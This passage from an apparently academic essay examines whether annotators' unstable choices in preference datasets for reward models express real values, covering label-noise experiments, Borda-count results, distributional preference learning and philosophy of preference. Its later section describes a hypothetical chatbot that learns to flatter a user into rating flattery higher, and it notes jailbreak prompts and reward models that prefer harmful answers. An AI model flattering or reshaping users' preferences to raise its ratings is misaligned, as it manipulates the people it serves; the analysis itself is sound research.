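Ghafouri and colleagues often accept this reading for constructed preferences, where a person's answers vary because she weighs different legitimate considerations each time. The reading fits Ines when she thinks of only one reason at a time, because her 70% chance of answering "for" describes her better than any single answer does.

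But they argue that random utility models don't distinguish people like Ines from people who have no preference, or whose answers depend on wording or order. Suppose an annotator always picks the answer on the left. If A is on the left three times out of four, the formula gives A a lead of 1.10, even though she has no preference for A. Developers can reduce this lead to zero by randomising the positions. They can't do the same with length, because it is part of the answer.

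Random guessing does less damage than these shared reactions. If an annotator has no preference and guesses at random, her answers alone correctly produce a score gap of zero. Her guesses shrink the gap only when developers mix them with other people's answers.

There is a further problem with treating a 60-40 split as a weak preference, which is that it may not stay weak. A language model that exactly maximises the reward minus the penalty for drifting, with $\beta$ as the size of the penalty, has

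$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(B)}\, e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

If the original model was equally likely to write either answer and $\beta$ is 1, a gap of 0.405 makes the new model favour A by 1.5 to 1, which matches the 60-40 split. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. Real training only approximates this result, but the trained model can still choose the preferred answer nearly every time, even when the reward model has accurately learned that the preference is slight.

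### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu tested how much label noise a reward model can tolerate, using HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with about 160,000 comparisons for training and 8,552 for testing. Wu swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs, then trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the resulting data.

Wu measured each model's accuracy, meaning how often it scored the chosen answer in a test pair higher, and the average gap between the two scores. According to a curve fitted to the results, the gap halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. The smaller model's accuracy hardly moved:

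| Labels swapped | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

At 50% the labels contain no information, and accuracy falls to chance.

Some of this follows from the arithmetic. If people favour A with probability $p$ and a share $s$ of the labels is swapped at random, the share of labels favouring A becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2s)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

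With $p = 0.75$ and a fifth of the labels swapped, the probability that a label favors A is 0.65. The reward gap drops from 1.10 to 0.62, but A keeps the higher reward as long as fewer than half of the labels are swapped. Accuracy depends only on which answer has the higher reward, so with plenty of data it should barely change.

A smaller gap isn't necessarily a problem either, because halving every gap has the same effect on the trained language model as doubling $\beta$, and developers can choose $\beta$ to compensate. It becomes a problem when some judgments are less stable than others. Suppose 75% of people prefer the more accurate answer and 75% prefer the more neutral one, but slips reverse 5% of the labels about accuracy and 30% of those about neutrality. The gaps would be 0.97 and 0.41, so the reward model would give accuracy more than twice as much weight as neutrality, although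 people care about both equally.

Accuracy can also stay steady while individual verdicts change. When 10% of the labels were swapped, the smaller model disagreed with its counterpart trained on clean labels on about 11% of test pairs. Nearly as many verdicts became right as became wrong, so accuracy fell by less than a point. Retraining on clean labels would probably change some verdicts too. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Correcting the ratings changed which answer was preferred in nearly half of the examples, but people discovered the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

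The models also relied more on length as the labels got worse. In the smaller model, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels swapped. With 50% swapped, the model had nothing to learn from the labels, and the correlation fell back to 0.15. But the rank correlation between length and reward was 0.39, so the model still tended to rank longer answers higher.

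Reversing labels had the most effect on close pairs. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the widest gaps, most of the signal remained. Reversing the 30% with the narrowest gaps removed almost all of it and changed the smaller model's verdict on 40% of test pairs. Annotators are least stable on close pairs, so this result makes their instability there harder to dismiss. But Wu reversed every one of these labels, while annotators who can't decide between two answers would reverse only about half of them.

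To see whether a worse reward model leads to worse answers, Wu used *best-of-N selection*, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the clean reward model to score the picks. Choosing with the clean model raised the score by 0.335, while choosing with a model trained with half the labels swapped left it essentially unchanged. The damaged models' own scores for their picks kept rising as N grew. This was bound to happen because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32, but a developer who looked only at those scores would see steady improvement. The experiment shows how far the damaged models depart from the clean one, but it doesn't show how much worse their picks would seem to users, because no people judged the selected answers.

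The swaps simulate unstable answers but don't measure how common they are. The retest by Abercrombie and colleagues gives a rough idea of how common they might be in real data. Their annotators changed 25.8% of their labels. If each person has a settled view and reports the wrong label with probability $e$, their two labels for the same text differ with probability $2e(1-e)$, so $e$ is about 15%. The smaller model's gap halved at close to that level of swapping, although those annotators were labelling contentious texts rather than comparing chatbot answers.

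The "clean" labels already contained some noise. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the HH-RLHF annotators only about 63% of the time, from which Wu infers that 10–15% of the labels were wrong. The same formula gives about 25% if researchers and annotators held the same views and made mistakes equally often. If they disagreed because their views differed in lasting ways, the true error rate could be much lower.

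Random swaps are also the mildest form of the problem because they favour no particular kind of answer. If 15% of annotators' choices came instead from a shared habit of picking the longer answer, the reward model would learn to score longer answers higher.

### What patterns do reward models pick up?

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven feedback datasets to find out what a reward model could learn from real annotators. The analysis left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and code.

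Their method subtracts the embedding of one answer in a pair from the embedding of the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to represent this difference with 32 features, of which only about four apply to a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on pairs where it is strong. Finally, the researchers estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

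These few features provided about two thirds of the improvement over guessing that a full reward model achieved. Some of the effects were large:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
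| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the last result and concluded that annotators were rejecting talk of sustainability because it had nothing to do with the question. Political values seem a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset meant to capture diverse values, described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. An annotator could consistently judge such talk irrelevant, and a reward model might still learn that sustainability is bad and apply this to a question about farming. Stable answers can therefore produce a "value" that none of the annotators hold, too.

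The dislike of uncertainty in HH-RLHF could have arisen in a similar way. Annotators may have wanted a helpful answer where one was possible, while the reward model learned to penalize all uncertainty. Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature even if it isn't the reason for people's choices. An annotator who likes lists and one who picks the answer with a list to avoid reading either answer contribute the same label.

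Preferences also differed between datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. The people, the prompts and the available answers all differed, so this doesn't show that anyone's taste is unstable. But developers often mix such datasets, and the reward model then has to fit both patterns with one score.

What a reward model learns depends partly on which answers annotators saw. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from many models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model instructed to express diverse values, and they differed more in content. If the two answers in every pair are equally secular, an annotator can't express a preference for a more traditional one, however strongly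 she holds it.

Once developers know about a feature, they can act on it. In many Arena comparisons, visitors had chosen an unsafe answer over a refusal. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of these labels and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its performance on other tests didn't get worse. The researchers reversed the labels because they considered the preference unsafe, not because they had found it unstable, and the visitors may have meant what they chose.

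### Hidden context

Perhaps developers could avoid these problems by keeping the disagreement instead of reducing it to one number. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse how the usual method handles disagreement. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, what day it is, which instruction she received, or a random error in her judgment.

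They prove that a reward model trained in the usual way ranks answers by their *Borda count*, after an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other answers:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ chosen over } b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair equally likely to come up.

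Suppose a user asks about a medicine, and the possible answers are a direct answer, the same answer with a long warning, and a refusal. Sixty annotators prefer them in that order. Another forty prefer the answer with the warning, then the refusal, then the direct answer.

| Answer | Beats the direct answer | Beats the warning | Beats the refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
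| With a warning | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Sixty percent of people prefer the direct answer to the one with a warning, but the reward model scores the one with a warning higher. The answer with a warning may be a decent compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But if the dataset had contained no refusals, the direct answer would have won 60 to 40. The ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers the developers included.

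Now suppose that the 40 have no view. If they toss coins, the averages become 80%, 50% and 20%, and the reward model ranks the answers exactly as the 60 people with a view do. If they instead pick the longer answer, and the answer with the warning is the longest and the direct answer is the shortest, they cast the same votes as 40 people who value caution, so the table doesn't change.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the reward model ranks answers by their average worth if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer's worth, and the noise isn't too unusual. This is a precise version of the claim that errors cancel. It requires people's judgments to be equally noisy about all answers, which seems unlikely when annotators know more about some topics than others.

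In one of their simulations, each option is a number from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone agrees that an option is worth its number. From 0.8 upward, an option is worth twice its number half the time and nothing otherwise, so its average worth is still its number. An option at 0.7 wins 80% of its comparisons, but one at 0.9 wins only 50%, because it loses to nearly everything whenever it is worth nothing. The reward model therefore ranks the better option lower just because judgments about it vary more.

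No better training method can fix this using comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons don't reveal which answer is worth more on average, because they record which answer people prefer but not how strongly. Their example is an assistant for college applicants. Most users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, while a minority badly needs the information. An assistant trained on everyone's choices learns to leave the information out.

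### A spread instead of a score

Their own method, *distributional preference learning*, gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the reward model predicts an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer, and the chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A 60-40 split could come from a small difference in averages with little spread or a large difference with a lot of spread. The model has to work out which from the pattern across many pairs.

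To test whether it does, the researchers used HH-RLHF, in which some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The training data didn't indicate which instruction applied to which pair. The method detected that this information was missing. The features of the answers accounted for 53% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on both sets of labels, compared with 89% for the helpfulness labels alone and 77% for the harmlessness labels alone.

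They then used the spread to make the model more cautious. A standard reward model trained on both sets of labels preferred the harmful answer to the safe one on 25.1% of *jailbreak* prompts, which users write to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Scoring each answer by the bottom end of its range lowered the rate to 13.4% in one version and 20.3% in the other. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions dropped by about two points.

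The method worked here because the conflict was between two real instructions. But hidden context includes random error as well as differences in values. An answer gets a wide range of scores if half of the annotators love it and half hate it, but it can also get one if everybody judges it erratically. Scoring answers by the bottom of their range would therefore steer the model away from subjects on which annotators were guessing, which is sensible for dangerous requests but not for unfamiliar ones.

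### One reward model per person

Another option is to give each annotator, or each user, a separate reward model. This serves both Ruth and Karl if their differences are lasting. But personalisation presupposes stable preferences, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, and Tom's reward model would learn from his guesses instead.

Movva and colleagues tried a limited version with Community Alignment. Of the features they examined, whether an answer used paragraphs or bulleted lists had the effect that varied most between annotators, by a clear margin. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The researchers fitted a general model to annotators who had done few comparisons. For each of the other annotators, they adjusted the weight on this one feature using up to 16 of the person's conversations, then tested the result on that person's remaining conversations.

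Prediction on new conversations improved by up to 1.1%, which is a small gain, but it comes from a single feature. Testing on new conversations matters because people can look consistent by chance. If people chose between paragraphs and lists at random, about 8% would pick the same format at least 12 times out of 16. A personalised model would treat some of these runs as preferences, but they wouldn't help it predict later choices. The gain therefore suggests that some annotators have a lasting preference about format, or at least a lasting habit.

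The method also limits the damage from guessing, because it starts from the average person's weight and moves away only as far as the individual's answers justify. Someone who answers at random because she has no preference will mostly be assigned the average weight. Movva and colleagues personalised only format, because adapting to people's politics could trap them in echo chambers.

### Juries and pluralism

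Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed *jury learning* in 2022 for tasks such as detecting toxic comments. Their model predicts how each annotator would label a comment. The developer then chooses whose views should count, for example by requiring that half of the jurors be women, and the system combines the predicted labels of a jury with that make-up. The developer therefore decides explicitly whose values prevail, whereas in an ordinary majority vote that depends on who was recruited to annotate.

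However, a juror who has no view still gets a vote. Her past labels contain no pattern, so the system has to predict her vote largely from similar people's labels. If she instead used a shortcut, such as treating every swear word as toxic, the system can predict her labels very well and will count the shortcut as her judgment.

In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three ways a model could be *pluralistic*. It could present the whole range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective on request, or give each answer as often as some population does. Unstable answers from annotators affect these goals very differently.

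Matching proportions is the approach most vulnerable to unstable answers. In the mostly guessing population, 20 people think the joke about the politician is acceptable and 80 toss a coin. A model that matched their answers would call the joke unacceptable 40% of the time, although nobody holds that view. It would do the same for the settled population, where 40 people do hold it.

Presenting the range of reasonable answers is safer, as long as someone judges reasonableness by the arguments rather than by counting votes, because guesses add to the vote count without adding arguments. Adopting a perspective on request avoids the problem if the user states the perspective. But the problem returns if developers infer what "nurses" or "conservatives" think from labels that many people in those groups gave without having a view.

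Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to filter out or downweight answers that reflect no preference before applying any of these methods. They write that it is an open empirical question whether this would produce a better reward model.

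## Must a judgment be stable to count as a person's value?

Developers who discard unstable answers as empty are relying on an argument like this one:

1. Values last.
2. Many annotators' answers don't last.
3. So those answers don't express values.

The second premise is true of many answers, though far more often of close calls than of easy ones. But the conclusion follows only if we also assume that a lasting value produces the same answer every time. It may not, since someone who values her health all her life may rest on Monday and go running on Tuesday.

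### How long does a value have to last?

If a value is a standard that a person uses to judge many cases and would endorse on reflection, it has to last for a while, because nobody can judge many cases by a standard that changes with each one. But it doesn't have to last for life. A woman who gives up meat at 30 for the animals' sake and starts eating it again at 40 still valued the animals' lives during those ten years.

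In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe preferences as layers of short-term wants, practical goals, a person's sense of who she is, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. Values are the most persistent layer, but they also shift between generations and over a lifetime. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) goes further and describes both values and preferences as "contextual, unstable, and social".

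The layers can conflict. An annotator who values thoroughness may pick the shorter answer at the end of a long day because she wants to finish, then pick the longer one the next morning without any change in what she values. So the first premise is roughly true of values, while the second is about choices, which can also come from the other layers.

### Torn between honesty and kindness

An annotator with lasting values can still give unstable answers when those values conflict. Suppose a user shows a chatbot the poem she will read at her brother's wedding tomorrow. One response tells her that the middle verses drag, and the other tells her that her brother will love the poem. An annotator who cares about both honesty and kindness might choose the first response today and the second next week.

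Psychologists call an annotator *ambivalent* if she has both positive and negative reactions to the same thing. An ignorant annotator might give the same answers as an ambivalent one, so it would be useful to tell them apart.

The political scientists Michael Alvarez and John Brehm developed a statistical method for this in the 1990s. Ordinary models of yes-or-no answers use characteristics such as religion and party to predict which side a person will take, and assume that everyone is equally predictable. Alvarez and Brehm let predictability vary:

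$$P(\text{yes}) = \Phi\left(\frac{x\beta}{e^{z\gamma}}\right)$$

Here $x\beta$ is how strongly a person's characteristics point towards "yes", $e^{z\gamma}$ is the spread of answers around that prediction, and $\Phi$ converts their ratio into a probability. If $x\beta$ is 1, the chance of a "yes" is 84% with a spread of 1 and 69% with a spread of 2. The variables in $z$, such as how much people know and how far their values conflict, might widen or narrow the spread.

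If people's answers are unpredictable because they know too little, the answers of those who know more should vary less. If people are torn, knowing more won't reduce the variation, and may increase it by giving them more reasons on both sides. Alvarez and Brehm concluded that Americans were ambivalent about abortion, but that unpredictable answers about racial policy came from a lack of information.

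The method needs only one answer per person, which is convenient but is also its main weakness, because one round of answers can't show whether similar people each waver or hold firm but different views.

Luttrell, Petty and Briñol (2020), in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, used repeated answers instead. Interviewers had asked registered voters in Florida early in 1999, and again that June, whether they were pro-choice or pro-life. Of 418 people, 104 (25%) gave a different answer the second time, though only 41 switched sides. Greater certainty went with more stable answers among people whose feelings were mostly on one side, but with less stable answers among people with mixed feelings. Luttrell and colleagues suggest that people who are certain trust whichever reaction comes to mind, so those with mixed feelings commit firmly to a different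 one each time.

In their earlier studies of students, this pattern depended on whether people had mixed reactions, not on whether they felt torn. Developers who only ask annotators whether they feel torn might therefore miss many who are ambivalent.

### When neither answer is better

The annotator might think of everything relevant and still be unable to rank the two responses. Philosophers call two values *incommensurable* if no common scale measures both. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom.

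The philosopher Ruth Chang uses the *small-improvement argument* to show that such options needn't be equally good. Suppose the annotator thinks neither response to the poem is better than the other. Someone then corrects a spelling mistake in the honest response, which makes it slightly better. If the two responses had been equally good, the honest one would now be better than the kind one. But the annotator still thinks neither is better, so the two responses weren't equally good to begin with.

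Chang thinks options like these can be compared, although some philosophers conclude that they can't. The honest response is clearly better than a kind but useless one. If someone improves the useless response in tiny steps until it becomes the kind response in the example, it is hard to believe that one of those steps makes the comparison impossible. She concludes that two options can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

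A common objection is that one response really is better, but the annotator can't tell which. John Broome argues instead that it is vague which is better, much as it can be vague whether a man is bald. On all of these accounts, an annotator can care about both honesty and kindness and still waver between the responses.

The Bradley-Terry formula can't represent options that are on a par. Suppose the annotator chooses between the honest and the kind response at random, but picks a corrected version of the honest response over the original 95% of the time. The formula then implies that she also picks the corrected honest response over the kind one 95% of the time, but she still does so only half the time. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons would predict that the corrected honest response beats the kind one 66% of the time, and that the kind one beats the original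 honest response 66% of the time, although the annotator has neither preference.

### Stable answers that express no value

A stable judgment may reflect a lasting misunderstanding rather than a value. An annotator who always takes "harmless" to mean "polite" would give consistent answers when retested, but those answers wouldn't express her view of harm.

Prejudice is a harder case. Suppose an annotator consistently rates answers written in a regional dialect as less intelligent. This pattern isn't one of her values if she would be embarrassed to discover it, however stable it is. But if she would defend it, it is one of her values, and developers have to decide whether to train on it. Retesting can't solve the problem Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn about, that a system trained on annotators' majority verdicts will almost certainly cause harm if most of them are insensitive to certain kinds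 of discrimination.

So stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for an answer to express a value, but it is still evidence of one. Suppose half of the answers to a question come from people with a relevant value, who repeat their answer 90% of the time, and the other half are coin tosses. If an answer changes on a retest, the chance that it came from someone with a value drops from 50% to 17%. But if the people with a value are torn and repeat their answer only 60% of the time, the chance drops only to 44%. A retest is therefore least informative when values conflict.

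### What is a preference supposed to be?

Unstable answers may express preferences even if they don't express values, depending on what a preference is. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, argues that economists use the word "preference" for a person's ranking of options in light of everything she thinks matters to the choice. Such a ranking "need not be stable or rationally defensible". Economists do assume that preferences stay much the same during the period they study, but Hausman treats this as an idealisation, like the assumption that people can rank every pair of options.

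By this definition, even a whim counts as a preference if it ranks the options and guides the choice. An annotator can therefore prefer one answer on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and have a real preference both times. So showing that annotators have preferences in this sense doesn't show that their answers express values.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues instead that when economists say someone prefers A to B, they need only mean that she chooses, or would choose, A over B. On this view, an annotator has no underlying preference that her choices could fail to reflect.

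Hausman objects that choices also depend on beliefs. He borrows an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala in which Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, but Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio and wrongly believes it is closed. Thoma would reply that Tony was choosing only among the restaurants he thought were open, so he didn't choose against Pizza Vesuvio. But to describe his choice this way, a researcher has to know what he believed, and watching him eat doesn't reveal that.

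Hausman's view is more useful for annotation, because a reward model has to score answers that no annotator has seen. He notes that someone's past vote helps predict her vote between two other candidates only if it is evidence of which policies and personalities she prefers. Similarly, a choice between two medical answers is a poor guide to the annotator's other choices if she rejected the better answer because she wrongly thought it contained an error.

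When someone's choices conflict, many economists assume that at least one is a mistake and try to work out what she would have chosen without the mistake. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises this approach. In one experiment it cites, the median value of a coffee mug was $3.12 among students who could choose between the mug and money, and $7.12 among students who had already received the mug and could sell it back. Receiving a mug first seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

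According to Infante and colleagues, economists who look for the true value imagine a perfectly rational person trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts her choices. Infante and colleagues call this person the *inner rational agent* and object that economists assume she is rational without explaining her psychology. They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. We can identify that mistake by comparing prices, but we have no similar way to determine what a mug is worth to someone.

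*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the search for true preferences by appealing to *structural rationality*, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reasons. This defense doesn't require the inner agent. But consistency only requires the students to give up one of the two prices, and doesn't determine which. Hausman also defends this kind of correction as a way to measure welfare, although Infante and colleagues acknowledge in their reply to him, *'On the Econ within'*, that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack.

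Infante and colleagues criticise the assumption that developers make when they treat all instability in annotators' judgments as noise around a true preference. The assumption is reasonable when annotators check facts, because the facts show which answer was a mistake. When annotators choose between an honest response and a kind one, there may be no true preference to recover.

### Public opinion does not exist

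The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu thought that polls go wrong before anyone answers. In "Public opinion does not exist", a lecture he gave in 1972, he attacked three assumptions:

- Everyone is able to produce an opinion.
- All opinions are worth the same.
- People agree on which questions are worth asking.

Non-attitudes contradict the first assumption, but Bourdieu gave a social explanation for them. People with less education are less likely to feel that political questions are theirs to answer, and they often use everyday morality to answer questions that pollsters meant politically. The questions also tend to reflect the concerns of whoever pays for the poll.

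Bourdieu allowed that people without a ready opinion may still have lasting interests and dispositions that they have never put into the pollster's terms. A fruit picker, for example, might waver over whether a chatbot's answer about migrant labour is "balanced" because she never judges anything by that word, yet care a great deal about what employers learn from it about her rights. Developers who keep her judgments record a view about balance that she doesn't have, but if they discard them, nothing in the data reflects her interests.

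His second objection is less damaging to annotation. He argued that opinions don't count equally in politics, because organised groups have far more force than isolated individuals, so a poll that adds up opinions gives a false picture of power. But developers usually aren't trying to measure power, and they may want to count people equally because politics doesn't.

### What are annotators there to do?

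The harm unstable answers do depends on why developers ask people for judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can have. Coyne doesn't discuss instability, but it causes different problems in each role.

When annotation is **extension**, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. Coyne places the InstructGPT paper here, since the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened out applicants partly for disagreeing with them. If annotators have this role, it doesn't matter whether their answers express their own values. An unstable answer is unreliable work, and the designers can overrule it. But retesting the annotators won't help if the designers themselves would answer differently next week.

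Designers can use annotators' judgments as evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive. Random mistakes affect these two uses differently. Suppose each annotator independently gives the wrong answer 15% of the time. On a factual question, a majority of five will still be right 97% of the time. But if the designers want to know how many people find a word offensive, and the true figure is 90%, the expected result is 78% ($0.9 \times 0.85 + 0.1 \times 0.15$), however many annotators they recruit.

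When annotators serve as an authority, they decide what the system should do, like a small legislature. Their answers count because of who they are, so Coyne thinks they must be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developers must agree to be bound by their decisions. He recommends this role for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election.

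Instability is a poor reason to discard an answer from someone with the authority to give it. Election officials don't cancel the votes of people who might have voted differently a week later. If less-educated annotators change their answers more often, discarding unstable answers would also make the group less representative and so weaken its claim to decide. The danger is that unstable answers can let someone else decide. If many annotators choose whichever response appears first, whoever orders the responses has the authority meant for the annotators.

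Instructions can also make judgments unstable by leaving the annotator's role unclear. Coyne points out that annotators told to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, their community's standards or their own. He suggests this may explain some of the disagreement between annotators. It could also make one annotator inconsistent, if she applies company policy in one session and her own standards in the next.

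### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences, stable or not, are the wrong thing to align AI with. They object that a preference is only a ranking and doesn't include the reasons for it. Values such as honesty and helpfulness are richer because they describe an answer as well as evaluate it. People construct their preferences from these values.

They propose to model a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs the results against each other where she can, and then decides. The annotator with the wedding poem may say every week that one response is more honest and the other kinder, and change only how she weighs honesty against kindness. If this is right, she has stable values and unstable preferences, and a label that records only her final choice leaves out her values.

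Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think people misdescribe what annotators do. An annotator who judges how well a response follows instructions is applying a standard, and her judgment may not match what she would want as a user. They think AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. A good assistant would accept that some choices are hard and not pretend to know which option is best.

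They think a reward model's single score may still be good enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, because people doing these tasks can usually weigh quality against cost, or time against comfort.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues believe that a rational agent can have gaps in its preferences, but this is disputed. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B, or between B and a slightly worse version of A. It might swap A for B, then swap B for the worse A, and end up with something it likes less than what it started with. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that incomplete preferences do lead to such losing strategies. *There are no coherence theorems* replies that none of the theorems people usually cite prove this. An agent can also avoid the loss by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. Real people do have such gaps, whether or not ideal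 agents would, so a method for learning from people has to allow for them.

A more practical objection is that someone still has to judge whether an answer meets the standard for a good assistant. If annotators do this, they may be as inconsistent about "good assistance" as they were about which answer they preferred. Using a standard does let developers treat that inconsistency as uncertainty about the standard, instead of wondering whether the annotator has values. But the people who write the standard may then overrule what a user wants, so it matters more who they are.

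The practice the critics attack is common. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 53% treated values as static.

These figures are less reliable than they look. Smart and colleagues picked the papers, all from 2016 to 2024, from those that cite at least one of four well-known papers on learning from human feedback, so it isn't surprising that most rely on preferences. They also counted a paper as treating values as static if it simply didn't explain how values change. The researchers agreed on that question only 51% of the time, a score of 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed 86% of the time (a score of 0.47) on whether a paper relied on preferences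 or principles, which makes the 82% figure for preferences more trustworthy than the 53% figure for static values.

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) recommends that researchers who measure only general preferences avoid the term "human values" unless they can justify it. To justify it for an annotation dataset, they would need to show what standards the annotators applied, which a retest alone can't show.

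### Which answer counts when someone changes?

In practice, developers usually count whichever answer they happened to collect. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that the training signal is fixed once the data are in, so the model keeps following the judgments in that data while its users change. If an annotator judged a pair in March but would reverse her verdict in June, the model learns the March verdict.

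Neither date makes an answer better. What matters is why she changed:

| Why the answer changed | Which answer should count |
|---|---|
| She learned a relevant fact | The later one |
| She was tired the second time | The earlier one |
| The wording or layout changed | Neither, without further questions |
| She thought of a different one of her own reasons | Both, as partial evidence |
| She came to hold a different value | The later one for her life now, if the change was legitimate |

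The first four rows are fairly easy to judge when researchers know why the answer changed. In the last row, nobody has made a mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people can change their values on purpose, such as by practising an art until they appreciate it or by adopting a new way of life. People's values also drift without a decision, and people adapt to what is available to them. A worker who has never had a say in her job might stop wanting one. Her later answer could be stable, but it would be odd to treat it as better evidence of her values than what she wanted before she gave up.

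A natural way to separate legitimate from arbitrary changes in judgment is to ask whether the person would still accept the change if she knew what caused it. An annotator would probably disown her second answer if she learned that she had switched because the responses swapped sides, but she would probably stand by it if she had switched because she had learned some medicine. This test can fail in the most important cases, such as addiction or oppression, because these may shape both a person's judgments and what she is willing to accept.

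Perhaps neither of her answers should count, and developers should go by what she would say after careful thought with all the facts. This suits cases where someone lacked information. In other cases, developers would have to guess at an answer that nobody has given, which again means imagining an inner rational agent. Careful thought also may not lead to a single answer. The annotator might think carefully about the wedding poem on two occasions and favour honesty the first time and kindness the second.

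It may then be best not to treat any of her answers as her verdict. The model could learn that honesty and kindness both matter and that reasonable people are torn between them, and could ask users which kind of feedback they want.

### When the AI causes the change

This becomes harder if the AI itself influences what people want. Suppose a user rates a chatbot's candid feedback 7 out of 10 each week and would at first rate flattery 5. After ten weeks of flattery, she is used to it and rates it 9. Over thirty weeks, a candid chatbot's ratings would total 210 and a flattering one's 230 ($10 \times 5 + 20 \times 9$), so a system that maximises her total ratings will flatter her. By her original standard, thirty weeks of flattery would total only 150.

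In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues model such situations by letting a person's reward function change over time, partly in response to what the AI does. They show that methods that assume fixed preferences can implicitly reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want.

They compare eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences and find that all eight either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious. In the example, going by the user's later ratings would justify the flattery that produced them. Going by her original ratings would prevent the flattery, but such a rule could also stop a chatbot from helping her enjoy poetry she disliked at first. Requiring her earlier and later selves to agree would rule out both the flattery and the help with poetry.

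Carroll and colleagues suggest there may be no straightforward solution. Retesting wouldn't reveal the problem, because after thirty weeks the user might rate flattery 9 every time a researcher asks.

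## Can better ways of asking produce judgments worth combining?

Developers can't always tell which of a person's changing judgments should count, but they decide how to ask. They can add options, repeat questions, train annotators or give people time to think. They can also stop relying on votes on individual answers.

### A button for "no view"

The easiest change is to let annotators say they have no view. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), human preference datasets rarely allow indifference between two answers, because indifference seems to convey nothing useful about the answers.

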